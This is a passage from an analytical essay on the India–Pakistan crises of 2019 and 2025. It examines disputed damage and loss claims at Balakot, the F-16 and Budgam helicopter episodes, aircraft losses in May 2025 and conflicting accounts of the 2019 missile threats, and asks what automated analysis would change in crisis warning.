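# Warning, damage claims and false reports in the India–Pakistan crises of 2019 and 2025, and what automated analysis would change

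## The two crises and the nuclear command systems behind them

India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons and both claim Kashmir, a Himalayan region divided between them since their first war in 1947–48. A de facto border, the Line of Control, separates the Indian-administered part from the Pakistani-administered part. The two countries fought again in 1965 and 1971, and each tested nuclear weapons in 1998. In February 2019 and again in May 2025 they attacked each other's territory, and both times the two governments gave incompatible accounts of what had happened. Officials had to work out quickly what was coming at them, what it had hit and what the other side wanted. Software can now do parts of that work, but whether it would make such a crisis safer depends on the task, because different tasks go wrong in different ways.

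### February 2019

On 14 February 2019 a suicide bomber attacked a convoy of Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama, in Indian-administered Kashmir, and killed 40 of them. India blamed a militant group based in Pakistan. In the early hours of 26 February Indian aircraft dropped bombs on what India called a terrorist camp near Balakot, which is outside Kashmir, in the Pakistani province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa. The two sides still dispute what the bombs hit. The strike departed from India's past practice. Mohan recounted in *Explained* (2019) that earlier Indian governments had told their forces not to cross the Line of Control even while fighting Pakistan in 1999, and had chosen not to use force after the Mumbai attacks of 2008.

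The next day, 27 February, the two air forces fought each other for the first time since 1971. Pakistan shot down an Indian jet and captured its pilot. It also convened its National Command Authority (NCA), the body that decides on nuclear use, and a senior official told India he hoped it knew what the NCA was. *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) interprets the remark as a thinly veiled nuclear threat. Threats of missile strikes followed, and then the crisis eased. Pakistan returned the pilot on 1 March.

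### April and May 2025

The second crisis was much larger, though it probably killed fewer than 200 people. That estimate comes from the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), which reconstructs the fighting from official briefings, debris and satellite images. Times below are local.

- 22 April: gunmen killed 26 civilians at Pahalgam, a tourist spot in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistani and Pakistan-trained militants, and Pakistan denied involvement. The next day India suspended the treaty that shares out the rivers of the Indus basin. Pakistan answered that it would treat any diversion of water as an act of war.
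- 7 May: shortly after midnight India struck nine sites that it called terrorist infrastructure, five of them in Pakistan-administered Kashmir and four in Pakistan's Punjab province. It left Pakistani military targets alone. Pakistan says that it shot down six Indian jets in reply.
- 7 to 9 May: according to India, Pakistan sent drones and missiles against fifteen places in northern and western India on the first night, and more drones on the second. Pakistan's military spokesmen denied this. On the morning of 8 May India sent loitering munitions, armed drones that circle in search of a target and dive on it, against Pakistani air defences, including a radar in Lahore. It says that it attacked four more air defence sites the following night.
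- 10 May: at about 2:30 in the morning India hit Nur Khan airbase at Rawalpindi, one of at least eleven sites that it struck that night. Pakistan fired Fatah-I and Fatah-II missiles at Indian bases, its first use of conventionally armed ballistic missiles against India. Later that day US President Donald Trump announced a ceasefire, and both governments confirmed it.

India and Pakistan disagree about who first sought the ceasefire. India says Pakistan's director-general of military operations proposed it. According to *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (Kimball and Liang, 2025), a Pakistani general said India had asked for one days earlier. Accounts also conflict over whether Pakistan's National Command Authority (NCA) met. According to reports on 10 May, the prime minister convened it, but the defence minister first played down the meeting and then said it had never happened.

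### Who decides on nuclear use

India also has an NCA, the Nuclear Command Authority. The prime minister chairs its Political Council, which alone can approve the use of nuclear weapons, and a military body, the Strategic Forces Command, carries out the order. IMPRI's *India’s Reported Deployment of 12 Nuclear Warheads* links this arrangement to a doctrine that India published in 2003.

In Pakistan the prime minister likewise chairs the NCA, whose members include senior officers and civilian officials. Its secretariat is the Strategic Plans Division (SPD), which dates from the command reforms of 1999 to 2001 and is led by a three-star army general, according to NTI's *Strategic Plans Division (SPD)*. A former SPD director quoted by Kristensen and colleagues lists operational planning, weapon development, storage, budgets and arms control among its duties. The SPD also controls the movement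 of all nuclear forces and would carry out an NCA decision to use them. An attacker planning a decapitation strike, meaning one that kills or cuts off the people who can order nuclear use, would therefore have reason to target the SPD as well as the prime minister. The SPD's offices are in Chaklala, a large military cantonment at Rawalpindi, next to the capital. Nur Khan airbase is in the same cantonment, a little over a kilometre away.

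Pakistan has since changed the leadership of this system. A constitutional amendment in November 2025 made the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, Chief of Defence Forces as well, a role that gives him full command over the SPD, according to Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025). The amendment also created the post of Commander of the National Strategic Command, and Pakistan's Press Information Department (2026) announced General Aamer Raza's appointment to it on 24 July 2026.

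Sources disagree about how much the amendment changes. StratNews Global, citing the newspaper Dawn, reported that the body under the prime minister keeps the final authority over nuclear use, while Raza takes operational control and the SPD continues as secretariat. It also reported talk that the prime minister's body will only be kept informed. A commentary in Asia Times argued instead that the amendment is a routine reorganisation that leaves nuclear authority with civilians. Both crises took place under the older arrangement.

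### Arsenals and declared policies

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, estimates that India had about 190 warheads in January 2026 and Pakistan about 170. The Federation of American Scientists also estimates 190 for India (DT Next, *India's nuclear arsenal estimated at 190 warheads*), but Kristensen and Korda work there, so the two estimates are not independent. Both figures are uncertain. Pakistan's stock of weapon-grade uranium and plutonium would in theory be enough for between 308 and 569 warheads, and the estimate of 170 rests on judgments about warhead designs, production rates and the number of launchers.

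In a crisis, how each country stores its warheads may matter more than how many it has. A former head of Pakistan's National Defence Complex said in 2013 that Pakistan keeps each warhead in three or four parts, each at a different location, and assembles it only at the last moment. If that still holds, preparing for nuclear use means moving those parts, which satellites may detect. Analysts long assumed that India also kept its warheads apart from its missiles. Kristensen and Korda now think India may have begun to put a small number of warheads on a single submarine for occasional patrols. Outside observers have much less to detect when a warhead is already on its missile.

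India says it will never use nuclear weapons first, while Pakistan refuses to make that pledge. In October 2026, India repeated an offer to write its pledge into a multilateral agreement, according to The Indian Awaaz's *India Reiterates Offer to Make Its Nuclear No-First-Use Commitment Part of a...* (2026). "Pakistan does not have a No First Use policy," said Khalid Kidwai, a retired general who advises its NCA, in May 2024. Pakistan calls its posture full spectrum deterrence, which means having weapons for every range up to 2,750 kilometres. These include Nasr, a short-range missile it built to deter a quick Indian ground attack.

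Pakistan's threshold for nuclear use is deliberately vague. Its defence minister told Reuters on 28 April 2025 that only a direct threat to the country's existence would justify nuclear use, but others have described the weapons as an answer to invasion on a much smaller scale. Pakistani officials also distrust India's no-first-use pledge. Two NCA advisers said in October 2026 that India was moving towards a posture capable of first use and that Pakistan would keep its "strategic ambiguity", according to the Express Tribune's *No to strategic imbalance* (2026), an editorial that sides with them. India therefore cannot know which conventional attack would trigger a nuclear response, and Pakistan's planners do not assume that an incoming Indian missile is conventional merely because of India's pledge.

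### Five tasks

Warning means detecting that an attack is coming or under way and identifying what kind it is. Assessment means judging what an attack did, who carried it out and what the attacker hoped to achieve. In practice, the two divide into five tasks.

| Task | An example from the two crises |
| --- | --- |
| Detect | Noticing that missiles are on their way to Nur Khan before they land |
| Identify | Telling whether one of those missiles carries a nuclear warhead |
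| Judge damage | Finding out whether the bombs at Balakot hit any buildings |
| Filter reports | Deciding whether to believe a Pakistani spokesman's claim, early on 10 May 2025, that six Indian missiles had come down inside India |
| Infer intent | Working out whether India, in hitting Nur Khan, was after the airbase or the SPD |

All of these are harder for India and Pakistan than they were for the United States and the Soviet Union, because India and Pakistan share a land border and many of their missiles and aircraft can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads.

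India and Pakistan can have much less time to detect an incoming missile than Russia and the United States, where a missile fired from one country takes about half an hour to reach the other. On 10 May 2025 India reportedly intercepted a Pakistani missile near Sirsa, 130 kilometres from the border. A weapon flying at one kilometre a second, roughly three times the speed of sound, covers that distance in a little over two minutes. Neither side could rely on watching for intruding aircraft, because pilots released their weapons from over their own territory, where a jet about to attack can look much like a jet on patrol. The Stimson Center found no evidence that any manned aircraft entered the other country's airspace during the four days of the 2025 crisis.

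Before impact, a defender cannot tell whether a missile carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead, a problem known as warhead ambiguity. Kristensen and Korda count India and Pakistan among the five states that field missiles built to carry either. The Fatah missiles Pakistan fired in 2025 were conventional, but a short-range ballistic missile coming out of Pakistan could also be a nuclear-capable Nasr. In August 2025 Pakistan announced an Army Rocket Force Command for conventional missiles and left nuclear delivery with the SPD, according to Small Wars Journal's *Pakistan's Army Rocket Force* (2025). Separate commands might help an analyst who has weeks to study garrisons, but they do little to help a radar operator identify a missile in flight.

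In March 2022, a quiet month between the two countries, India mistakenly launched what appeared to be a BrahMos, a cruise missile it developed with Russia. The missile flew 124 kilometres into Pakistan. Pakistani officials said that India never used the military hotline to alert them. Pakistan reportedly grounded all aircraft for nearly six hours and put front-line bases on high alert.

Damage is ambiguous for a related reason. Some of the Pakistani bases that India hit in 2025 probably have nuclear missions alongside their ordinary ones, so India may see a wrecked hangar as a conventional loss while Pakistan's military sees it as a loss of nuclear capability. Short distances also let both sides use small drones, whose small warheads leave little damage visible to satellites. The largest Pakistani drone that the Stimson Center identified from debris in India carries a warhead perhaps a tenth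 the size of an Indian cruise missile's, or smaller.

The fighting took place within earshot of big cities (the blasts at Nur Khan woke people in Islamabad), and residents can post what they hear and film before any official has checked it. Some of what spreads is misinformation, which is false, and some is disinformation, which people spread knowing it is false. Because nuclear and conventional sites lie close together, a video of an explosion on a hillside can become a story about a radiation leak.

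Inferring intent depends on all the other tasks, so an error in any of them can lead to a misjudgment of intent, as the events of 8 May 2025 illustrate. India described its attack on Pakistani radars that morning as a response to the previous night's drones, "in the same domain, with the same intensity". But Pakistan had publicly denied sending any drones, so to the Pakistani public India was attacking again without cause. Pakistan's chief military spokesman said that India had "lost the plot". Even Pakistanis who believed India's account may have seen the attack as escalation, because India had targeted Lahore and Karachi, Pakistan's largest cities, in response to attacks on much smaller Indian cities.

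### What counts as automated analysis

Automated analysis is the use of software to classify sensor data, combine reports from several sources or draft assessments. One program might label a radar track as a cruise missile, another might compare satellite images from before and after a strike, and a language model might summarise a night's field reports. Each is a decision-support system as long as it only sorts information or suggests options and a person decides. The term does not cover machines that launch weapons.

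India and Pakistan keep largely secret how much of this they already use in their nuclear forces. Kristensen and Korda write that artificial intelligence now contributes to many nuclear command systems around the world. They say it is usually assumed to do mainly support work, such as predicting maintenance needs, running training simulators and routine monitoring, and to have no role in launch authority, targeting or crisis decision support. That assumption is made for lack of data, and the five tasks are very close to crisis decision support, where it matters most whether the assumption is right. India's speaker at the United Nations in October 2026 insisted that decisions on nuclear use must remain under human control, The Indian Awaaz reported. A government could meet that requirement and still let software prepare everything the human sees before deciding.

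## Judging what was hit: damage and loss claims in 2019 and 2025

Damage assessment means working out from images, sensors and witnesses what a strike hit and destroyed. Of the five tasks, this is the one where outsiders can best check the two governments' claims, because craters, wreckage and roofs usually remain in place long enough to be photographed. Both governments announced results early in both crises, and later evidence gives little support to much of what they announced.

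### Balakot: the claims and the images

On 26 February 2019 India's foreign secretary, Vijay Gokhale, said the strike near Balakot had hit a training camp of Jaish-e-Mohammed (JeM), the militant group India blamed for Pulwama. He said it had killed "a very large number" of fighters, trainers and commanders, according to ISAS (2019), a research institute in Singapore. Another official told reporters that day that about 300 militants had died, and on 3 March the president of the governing party said more than 250 had.

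At 7:42 that morning, some four hours after the explosions, Pakistan's military spokesman, Major General Asif Ghafoor, had already tweeted that Indian aircraft had crossed the Line of Control and gone back. He later said that they had dropped their bombs on uninhabited land when challenged. Pakistan admitted damage only to a wooded hillside. A local van driver told Reuters that no people had died, only some pine trees and a crow.

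The Reuters report *Satellite images show buildings still standing at Indian bombing site* (Howell, Doyle and Scarr, 2019) describes two visits that the reporters' colleagues made to the area in the first three days. Villagers pointed to four craters and some splintered pines, and medical staff at two local health facilities had seen no casualties. But Pakistan kept journalists out of the camp itself for more than a month, so they had to judge the buildings from satellite images.

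Two early studies tried to find where the bombs had landed. DFRLab, a unit of the Atlantic Council in Washington that investigates false reports, published *Surgical Strike in Pakistan a Botched Operation?* (2019) on 28 February. It matched photographs and video from the ground to satellite views, then compared Planet Labs satellite images from 25 and 27 February. It found changes only in the woods, about 100 metres from the nearest building. Tail fins in Ghafoor's photographs closely resembled those of the SPICE 2000, an Israeli guided bomb. In an article reprinted by The Wire, Nathan Ruser of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) searched a Planet Labs image of 27 February for lost vegetation and found three impact areas, 150 to 200 metres from the edge of the camp. Neither study gives the resolution of its images. DFRLab conceded that low resolution could hide damage to buildings,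 though it thought this highly improbable.

Sharper pictures came out on 6 March. Howell and colleagues had a Planet Labs image from 4 March that showed details as small as 72 centimetres. At least six buildings were standing, and the site looked virtually unchanged from April 2018, with no visible roof holes, scorching or blown-out walls. Jeffrey Lewis, who had analysed satellite images of weapons sites for 15 years, saw no bomb damage in that picture or in three others from the same day. A second company, European Space Imaging, published an image at 50-centimetre resolution from 27 February, the day after the strike. Its *PAKISTAN* (2019) reported "no large distinguishable holes" in the roofs.

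ASPI analysts returned to the subject on 27 March in The Strategist's *India's strike on Balakot*. Using the 50-centimetre image, they called the roofs conspicuously undamaged. Jane's, the defence publisher, also concluded that no weapon had struck the buildings, according to The Citizen's *Jane's Defence Weekly Says Targets Not Hit by Indian Military*. But Jane's supported India on one point, as an image from August 2018 showed about 40 people lined up at the site, contradicting press reports that the camp was no longer in use.

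### Could the bombs have left only small holes?

Indian officials replied that people were looking for the wrong kind of damage, because the aircraft had dropped a penetrating version of the SPICE 2000, which pierces a roof and explodes inside. ThePrint gave its explosive weight as 95 kilograms in one report and 70 to 80 in another, compared with more than 400 for the ordinary version. Such a bomb would kill the people in a room but might leave the walls standing.

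A bomb can wreck the inside of a building and leave little damage visible from above. Agarkhedkar (2019), in *Balakot and the problem of Battle Damage Assessment*, recalled that a US survey after the Second World War compared damage estimates from aerial photographs with what investigators found on the ground, and that photo analysts had struggled with bombs that exploded well below the roof. His modern example is a hangar at Syria's T-4 airbase that Israel hit in April 2018. It lost a few panels on the outside, but the interior was almost completely wrecked. India also had evidence from a 2016 test of the SPICE 2000, in the form of a picture published by NDTV that showed one small hole in the roof of the building it hit.

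The argument therefore depends on whether the published images could have shown such holes. NDTV's *What Unreleased Satellite Images Of The Balakot Strikes Show* described a picture, obtained from an unnamed partner country, showing three one-metre holes in a hostel roof. B. S. Dhanoa, who commanded India's air force during the crisis, has since spoken of an 80-centimetre hole. A pixel records the average brightness of the patch of ground it covers, so a hole smaller than a pixel only darkens that pixel. The table compares both hole sizes with the pixels of the two public images and, for reference, those of a sharper image. It treats stated resolution as pixel width.

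| Pixel width | One-metre hole | 80-centimetre hole |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 72 cm (Planet Labs, 4 March) | 1.4 pixels across, area of 1.5 pixels | 1.1 pixels across, area of 1.0 pixel |
| 50 cm (WorldView-2, 27 February) | 2.0 pixels across, area of 3.1 pixels | 1.6 pixels across, area of 2.0 pixels |
| 40 cm | 2.5 pixels across, area of 4.9 pixels | 2.0 pixels across, area of 3.1 pixels |

The hole's position on the pixel grid also matters. Suppose a one-metre hole is centred on the corner where four pixels meet. With 72-centimetre pixels, the hole covers only 38% of each, and four slightly darker pixels could be mistaken for a stain. With 50-centimetre pixels, it covers 79% of each, which should make a visible dark spot on a pale roof.

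The Indian defence website IDRW quotes Dhanoa as saying that an analyst needs at least two pixels across the hole. By his own rule, the Reuters image could not have shown holes of either size. The 50-centimetre image was just sharp enough to show the holes that NDTV described, but not the smaller one. Even then, two pixels are enough to notice a spot but far too few to tell whether it is a bomb hole, a vent or a shadow. Software that compares images from before and after a strike is limited by the same resolution.

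With spots this small, analysts can also see what they expect to see. On the day that Lewis reported no damage, NDTV's *Before And After Satellite Images Of Jaish-e-Mohammed Camp Show Possible Bomb Impact* (2019) pointed to four likely entry holes on the largest building. The three holes in NDTV's later report were on a different building. According to Herald, a Pakistani magazine, Indian officials first told reporters that the Pakistani army had put new roofs on within two days, but said the smudges were the holes after an image with smudges appeared. The Centre for Air Power Studies (2025), an Indian institute, still argues that Pakistan covered the holes quickly and badly. A sharper camera would not have shown a hole if someone had patched it neatly before the satellite passed on 27 February.

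The public images rule out the destruction of the camp and a hit by the ordinary SPICE 2000, which would have wrecked any of these buildings. They cannot rule out a few small holes, or deaths under an intact roof. ASPI's analysts believe that even the reduced charge would have left visible damage. NDTV's own figures lend this some support, since they imply that three bombs would have set off between 210 and 285 kilograms of explosive inside a hostel of about 12 metres by 11.

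The craters are harder for India to explain than the roofs. Officials cited by NDTV said that India dropped five bombs and that all five hit their targets. NDTV's account does not mention the four craters that villagers showed Reuters among the trees. Unless something else made those craters, at most one of the five bombs could have hit the buildings.

ASPI's analysts suggested that the bombs may have missed because nobody converted the target heights from one measuring system to another. Half of all SPICE 2000 bombs should land within three metres of the aim point, so chance cannot account for three misses of well over 100 metres, all in nearly the same direction, but a shared error could. Satellite navigation measures height from a smooth mathematical model of the Earth, while many maps measure it from sea level, and in north-eastern Pakistan the two differ by about 33 metres. Without a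 conversion, each bomb would have flown on a slant through a point about 33 metres above its target and hit the slope beyond and below it. The reconstructed paths point back to the area where India says its aircraft released the bombs. The analysts say that this may not be the explanation.

Dhanoa called it naive to think that India lacked its own elevation data. His reply addresses the claim that the terrain data was bad, but a conversion error could happen even with good data. Ruser had earlier raised a third possibility, that India missed on purpose to satisfy voters without killing anyone, and the craters are consistent with that too.

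No image could have settled the death toll. Agarkhedkar cites an Indian intelligence finding of 300 active mobile phones at the camp in the days before the strike. That matches the first official figure for the dead, so officials may have counted the people present and assumed that the bombs killed them. The journalist Francesca Marino's sources gave a lower figure of 40 to 50 dead. In a recording that NDTV described, a speaker at a JeM event acknowledged the strike but said that nobody had died.

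### The missing F-16

The air battle of 27 February started a second dispute while the first was still going on. Pakistan said that day that it had shot down two Indian jets. India admitted losing one MiG-21 and said that it had shot down a Pakistani aircraft, according to a New York Times report that Small Wars Journal carried. India said the aircraft was an American-made F-16 fighter and credited Wing Commander Abhinandan Varthaman, the pilot whom Pakistan captured, with shooting it down.

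On 28 February India displayed a piece of an American air-to-air missile that, in Pakistan's fleet, only the F-16 can carry. This was good evidence that F-16s had taken part, which Pakistan denied, but it did not show whether one had crashed. On 8 April, The Hindu reported, the Indian air force showed two still images from an airborne radar; a Pakistani aircraft appeared in the first but not the second. The air force also cited sightings of several parachutes and intercepted Pakistani radio messages about two captured pilots, but did not release the messages.

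The War Zone (2019), a defence news site, listed other reasons why a radar track might vanish. Mountains or jamming can hide an aircraft. An airborne radar also filters out objects moving neither towards it nor away from it, so a jet can disappear from the screen by turning. Two stills cannot show whether the track came back a few seconds later. Reports of a second pilot may also have come from confusion. Pakistan at first reported more than one Indian airman on the ground, but both countries now agree that it held only Varthaman.

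A reported US count of Pakistan's F-16s contradicted India's claim to have shot one down. On 4 April 2019, Foreign Policy magazine quoted two unnamed US defence officials as saying that US personnel had counted the aircraft and found none missing, according to Bloomberg. The count is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a Pentagon spokesperson told the Hindustan Times that the department was not aware of any such investigation, and the State Department declined to comment. The War Zone also doubted a report that Pakistan had gathered all of its roughly 76 F-16s at one base for the inspection, because some must have been disassembled for maintenance.

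DFRLab's *IN DEPTH* (2019), published on 1 May, identified every recorded fragment of wreckage and found that all of them probably came from one MiG-21, tail number CU-2328. A MiG-21 carries four missiles. The investigators found the remains of four at the crash site, including two R-73s, the type with which Varthaman had supposedly hit the F-16. A photograph showed the motor of an R-73 still attached to its launcher. If all four missiles came down with the aircraft, he had fired none. The evidence for one of the R-73s is weaker, because it appears only in a tweet of 17 March and DFRLab could not rule out that someone had added it.

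The fragments also undercut Pakistan's claim, since they showed no sign of a second Indian jet. India made the same point in a statement on its Cairo embassy's website, asking where the fuselage was. But that question also applies to the F-16. No picture of a crashed F-16 has surfaced, although pictures of the MiG's wreck were online within days. The best reading is that India lost one jet in the battle and Pakistan lost none. India's air force has not accepted this, and its chief repeated the F-16 claim in October 2019.

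### The helicopter at Budgam

India did lose a second aircraft that morning, to its own missile. While the jets fought about 100 kilometres away, the air defence crew at Srinagar airbase in Kashmir fired an Israeli-made Spyder missile at an Indian Mi-17 helicopter returning to the base. The helicopter came down at Budgam, and all six airmen aboard and a civilian died.

The air force had the information that would have saved them. ThePrint's *IAF probe confirms 27 February Budgam chopper crash* gives the findings of the inquiry, as unnamed sources described them:

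- Air traffic controllers were in contact with the helicopter and knew that it was coming back.
- The regional command network, which tracks aircraft arriving from Pakistan, had not marked it as hostile.
- The helicopter's transponder, which answers a radar with a coded signal that identifies it as friendly, was off. Air headquarters had ordered crews to keep transponders on, but at Srinagar they habitually switched them off because the signal interfered with civilian traffic and could give them away to the enemy.
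- The missile crew believed that a drone was approaching.

So the crew saw a blip with no friendly signal during an air battle, and nobody told them what the controllers knew. Reports differ on what the crew thought it was. The Weekend Leader's *IAF boss accepts shooting down own chopper was 'big mistake'* reports that they mistook it for an incoming missile. According to The Wire's *IAF Confirms Budgam Chopper Crash Was Caused by 'Friendly Fire'*, air traffic control had also called the helicopter back to the base, but a defence official thought it should have sent the helicopter somewhere safer.

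A silent transponder is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile when a country's own crews routinely turn theirs off. Software that treated silence as a sign of hostility would have made the same mistake faster, unless it also had the air traffic controllers' information.

The air force admitted on 4 October 2019, 219 days after the crash, that friendly fire was the cause. Deccan Herald called it the first official admission. The press had raised the possibility by the end of March, and in April the analyst Ajai Shukla reported political pressure to hold back the findings until after the general election. The air force denied this. It moved to press charges days after voting ended in May. In 2023 a court martial found the base's chief operations officer guilty on five counts, including ordering the shot, and ordered his dismissal, according to ThePrint's *Military Court orders dismissal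 of IAF officer for shooting down own chopper*. The Hindu reported that the order still needed confirmation while a case was before the courts.

### Losses in May 2025

On 7 May 2025 India released video and satellite images of its strikes at a press conference, whereas it had stayed silent after Balakot. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) interprets the release as a lesson learned from 2019. An industry official told Defstrat, an Indian defence magazine, that India also had radar satellites that can image the ground through cloud. The images were much less useful for establishing who had died. India said that it had killed over 100 terrorists, and Pakistan said that 40 civilians had died. The Stimson Center doubts that many militants were at the sites, because Pakistan had expected an attack and had reportedly been emptying likely targets.

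The two governments' accounts of one strike nearly agreed within a day. India said on 8 May that it had "neutralized" an air defence radar at Lahore. Pakistan's spokesmen acknowledged that one of that morning's attacks had injured four soldiers and partly damaged equipment.

Aircraft losses were harder to verify than damage to buildings. Satellites can photograph a building such as a hangar at Nur Khan again later, but crews can clear a wreck from a field in a day or two. The Stimson Center's paper collects most of the early evidence. The table's source for the later admissions is *印度不肯公布战损，英国报告：印军“阵风”又少3架* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha), and the newest figures come from Outlook India's *India's Rafales At 32, Pakistan's Erieyes At 7* (2026). The French-made Rafale is India's most modern fighter.

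| Date | Who | Claim or finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7–15 May 2025 | Pakistan | Shot down six Indian jets on 7 May, three of them Rafales |
| 7 May 2025 | Local officials in Indian-administered Kashmir, to Reuters | Three aircraft came down there |
| 9 May 2025 | Washington Post | Three crash sites in India; one Rafale and one Mirage 2000 identified |
| 11 May 2025 | Indian Air Force | Losses are part of combat; all pilots are home |
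| By 12 May 2025 | India | Shot down Pakistani aircraft (Stimson Center: plausible but unsupported) |
| 28 May 2025 | Stimson Center | Evidence that Pakistan brought down up to four Indian aircraft |
| 31 May 2025 | Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff | India lost aircraft, number withheld; six is wrong |
| June 2026 | Indian Air Force | Maintenance tender covers all 36 Rafales |
| November 2026 | FlightGlobal, a British aviation publisher | 32 active Indian Rafales, down from 35; seven Pakistani Erieye radar aircraft, down from nine |

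The evidence that India lost at least two aircraft is good. Journalists identified debris from two types that Pakistan does not fly, US officials told Reuters that at least two aircraft were lost, and 观察者网 reported that the head of the French armed forces later confirmed the loss of one Rafale. The evidence for a third and fourth loss is weaker. The Stimson Center also notes that the cause of the losses is unsettled. Fighters or ground-based missiles could have brought the aircraft down, and so could India's own air defences, as happened at Budgam.

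The 2026 inventory figures have revived the argument but added little to it. The Express Tribune's *UK magazine listing points to loss of four Indian Rafales* (2026) subtracted the 32 Rafales listed as active from the 36 that India bought. Madhyamam's *FlightGlobal says active IAF Rafale jets down to 32* (2026) reported that India's defence ministry rejected the figure. FlightGlobal's data come mainly from sightings, flight tracking and published defence information, so an aircraft that has not crashed may drop out of the count if nobody has seen it for a year. The edition published at the end of 2025 listed 35 Rafales, but it should already have shown 32 or 33 if the count had registered three or four losses from that May. The publisher gives no reason for the change. Treating the directory as proof of lost Rafales would also mean accepting that Pakistan lost two radar aircraft.

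India's counter-evidence is no stronger. Defence officials quoted in IANS's *'Disinformation debunked'* (2026) call the tender proof that every Rafale survived. But the air force wrote the tender and could have given the number of aircraft it originally bought, whether or not any were lost. The tender plans about 2,250 flying hours over five months, which is about 62 hours each for 36 aircraft or 70 each for 32. Both are plausible, so the planned hours don't show how many aircraft survived. IANS also argues that several jets that Pakistani accounts had declared destroyed later flew again. This argument is better in principle, because a dated photograph of a particular tail number can disprove a claim about that aircraft.

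### Where the time went

Very little of this evidence was published in time for anyone to act on it. In 2019, DFRLab's first study came out between India's bombing of Balakot on 26 February and the return of its pilot on 1 March. The sharp images came out eight days after the strike and ASPI's explanation 29 days after it. The reported F-16 count followed 36 days after the air battle, and the wreckage study 63 days after it. In 2025 the fighting lasted four days. The Washington Post identified two aircraft types on the third day, and the Stimson Center's assessment appeared 18 days after the ceasefire. India first openly admitted its losses 24 days after they happened, and nineteen months later it has still not published a number.

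Analysis accounts for only part of the delay. A satellite took the 50-centimetre image of Balakot one day after the strike, but the public did not see it for another week. Air traffic controllers at Budgam knew whose helicopter it was before the missile was fired. India knew in May 2025 how many of its aircraft had not returned. Faster software could have shortened the work on the MiG's fragments, but in the other cases someone already had the answer and was withholding it.

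Governments see more than the public does, but perhaps not much more in the first hours. According to NDTV, a satellite passed over Balakot in the hours after the strike, but there was cloud and it did not capture the detail the government wanted. Gokhale announced the "very large number" of dead that same day.

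## The missile threats of February 2019 and how they were passed on

India reportedly threatened to fire missiles at Pakistan on the night of 27–28 February 2019. None was fired, so there are no craters to photograph, and nearly all the evidence is testimony, much of it given weeks or years later. Witnesses disagree about the number of missiles, their targets and whether India made a threat at all.

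The accounts agree on the setting. By the evening of 27 February, videos of the captured Indian pilot, bloodied and blindfolded, were spreading in India shortly before a general election. The US president, his secretary of state and his national security adviser were in Hanoi for a summit with North Korea. On the afternoon of 28 February, Pakistan's prime minister, Imran Khan, told parliament that Pakistan would release the pilot.

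### Six missiles, nine or twelve

In March 2019 Reuters pieced together an account of the reported threats, which VOA News carried. On the evening of 27 February, India's national security adviser, Ajit Doval, spoke over a secure line to Asim Munir, who then ran Pakistan's Inter-Services Intelligence and now leads its armed forces. According to an Indian government source, Doval said that India was prepared to escalate. Two other sources, a Pakistani minister and a Western diplomat in Islamabad, each confirmed that India had threatened to use six missiles, but neither specified who had made the threat or who had received it. The minister added that Pakistan had promised to fire three missiles for every Indian one. An Indian official told Reuters that India was not aware of any missile threat.

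Later accounts added or changed details. Tim Willasey-Wilsey, a former British diplomat, wrote in The Cipher Brief (2019) that Doval had allegedly threatened Munir with up to six missiles against terrorist targets. Reuters had not reported that Doval mentioned missiles, and its figure was "at least six". The Pioneer, an Indian newspaper, overstated the denial in its headline, which said India had rejected the report, although the official had only denied knowing of a threat.

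The figure of nine missiles comes from Ajay Bisaria, then India's high commissioner (ambassador) to Pakistan, who spent that week in Delhi. In *Pulwama*, he attributes the number to a Pakistani army message and neither confirms nor denies that India had readied nine missiles. In 2024, a columnist in the Pakistani newspaper The News still mocked the nine missiles as an Indian fiction.

Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, gave a third figure for the number of missiles at an election rally on 21 April 2019. NDTV (2019) quoted him as saying that a senior American official had spoken of 12 Indian missiles, and that Pakistan would have faced a "night of slaughter" had it not announced the pilot's return. Modi added that he himself had nothing to say about this. Lewis writes in *Night of Murder* that Modi repeatedly stressed that the threat was real. That overstates at least this speech, in which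 Modi implied the threat but left himself room to deny it.

Six years later, unnamed Pakistani sources gave new details in The News' *How Pak-India war was prevented after Pakistan counter strike, Abhinandan capture* (2025). They said that Pakistan had intelligence of an attack planned for nine that evening on its air bases with BrahMos cruise missiles, and that the army chief, General Qamar Javed Bajwa, had promised to fire two missiles for each Indian one. Pakistan's reply would have been between 12 and 36 missiles, depending on which reported threat is paired with which reported promise.

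Mike Pompeo, the US secretary of state, and John Bolton, the national security adviser, were in Hanoi at the time and also wrote about the crisis. Pompeo recalled that India and Pakistan each believed the other was preparing nuclear weapons (quoted in Dawn, *US ‘prevented’ South Asia nuclear war in 2019, claims Pompeo*, 2023). Bolton remembered hours of phone calls about a crisis that had perhaps never existed "in substance" (reported in ThePrint, *India-Pakistan Balakot tensions were never really a crisis ‘in substance’*).

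| Who | When | Account | Interest in giving it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imran Khan | 28 February 2019 | A missile attack threatened overnight; Pakistan's army stood ready | Freeing the pilot without looking weak |
| Pakistani minister, to Reuters | March 2019 | India threatened six missiles; Pakistan promised three for one | Showing India as reckless and Pakistan as unafraid |
| Indian official, to Reuters | March 2019 | Not aware of any missile threat | Showing India as restrained |
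| Modi | April 2019 | An American official spoke of 12 missiles | Winning an election |
| Bolton | 2020 | Many calls, perhaps no real crisis | None obvious; Reuters' sources had credited him with helping to end it |
| Pompeo | January 2023 | Each side feared the other's nuclear preparations | Credit for himself and his staff |
| Bisaria | By 2024 | Pakistan reported nine missiles; Indian pressure worked | Credit for Indian diplomacy |
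| Pakistani sources, to The News | March 2025 | BrahMos attack due at 9 p.m.; Pakistan promised two for one | Credit for Bajwa; they also criticise Khan |

### How the warning travelled

Bisaria gives the fullest account of how the threats were passed on. He learned the Islamabad part afterwards from a diplomat of one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the P5).

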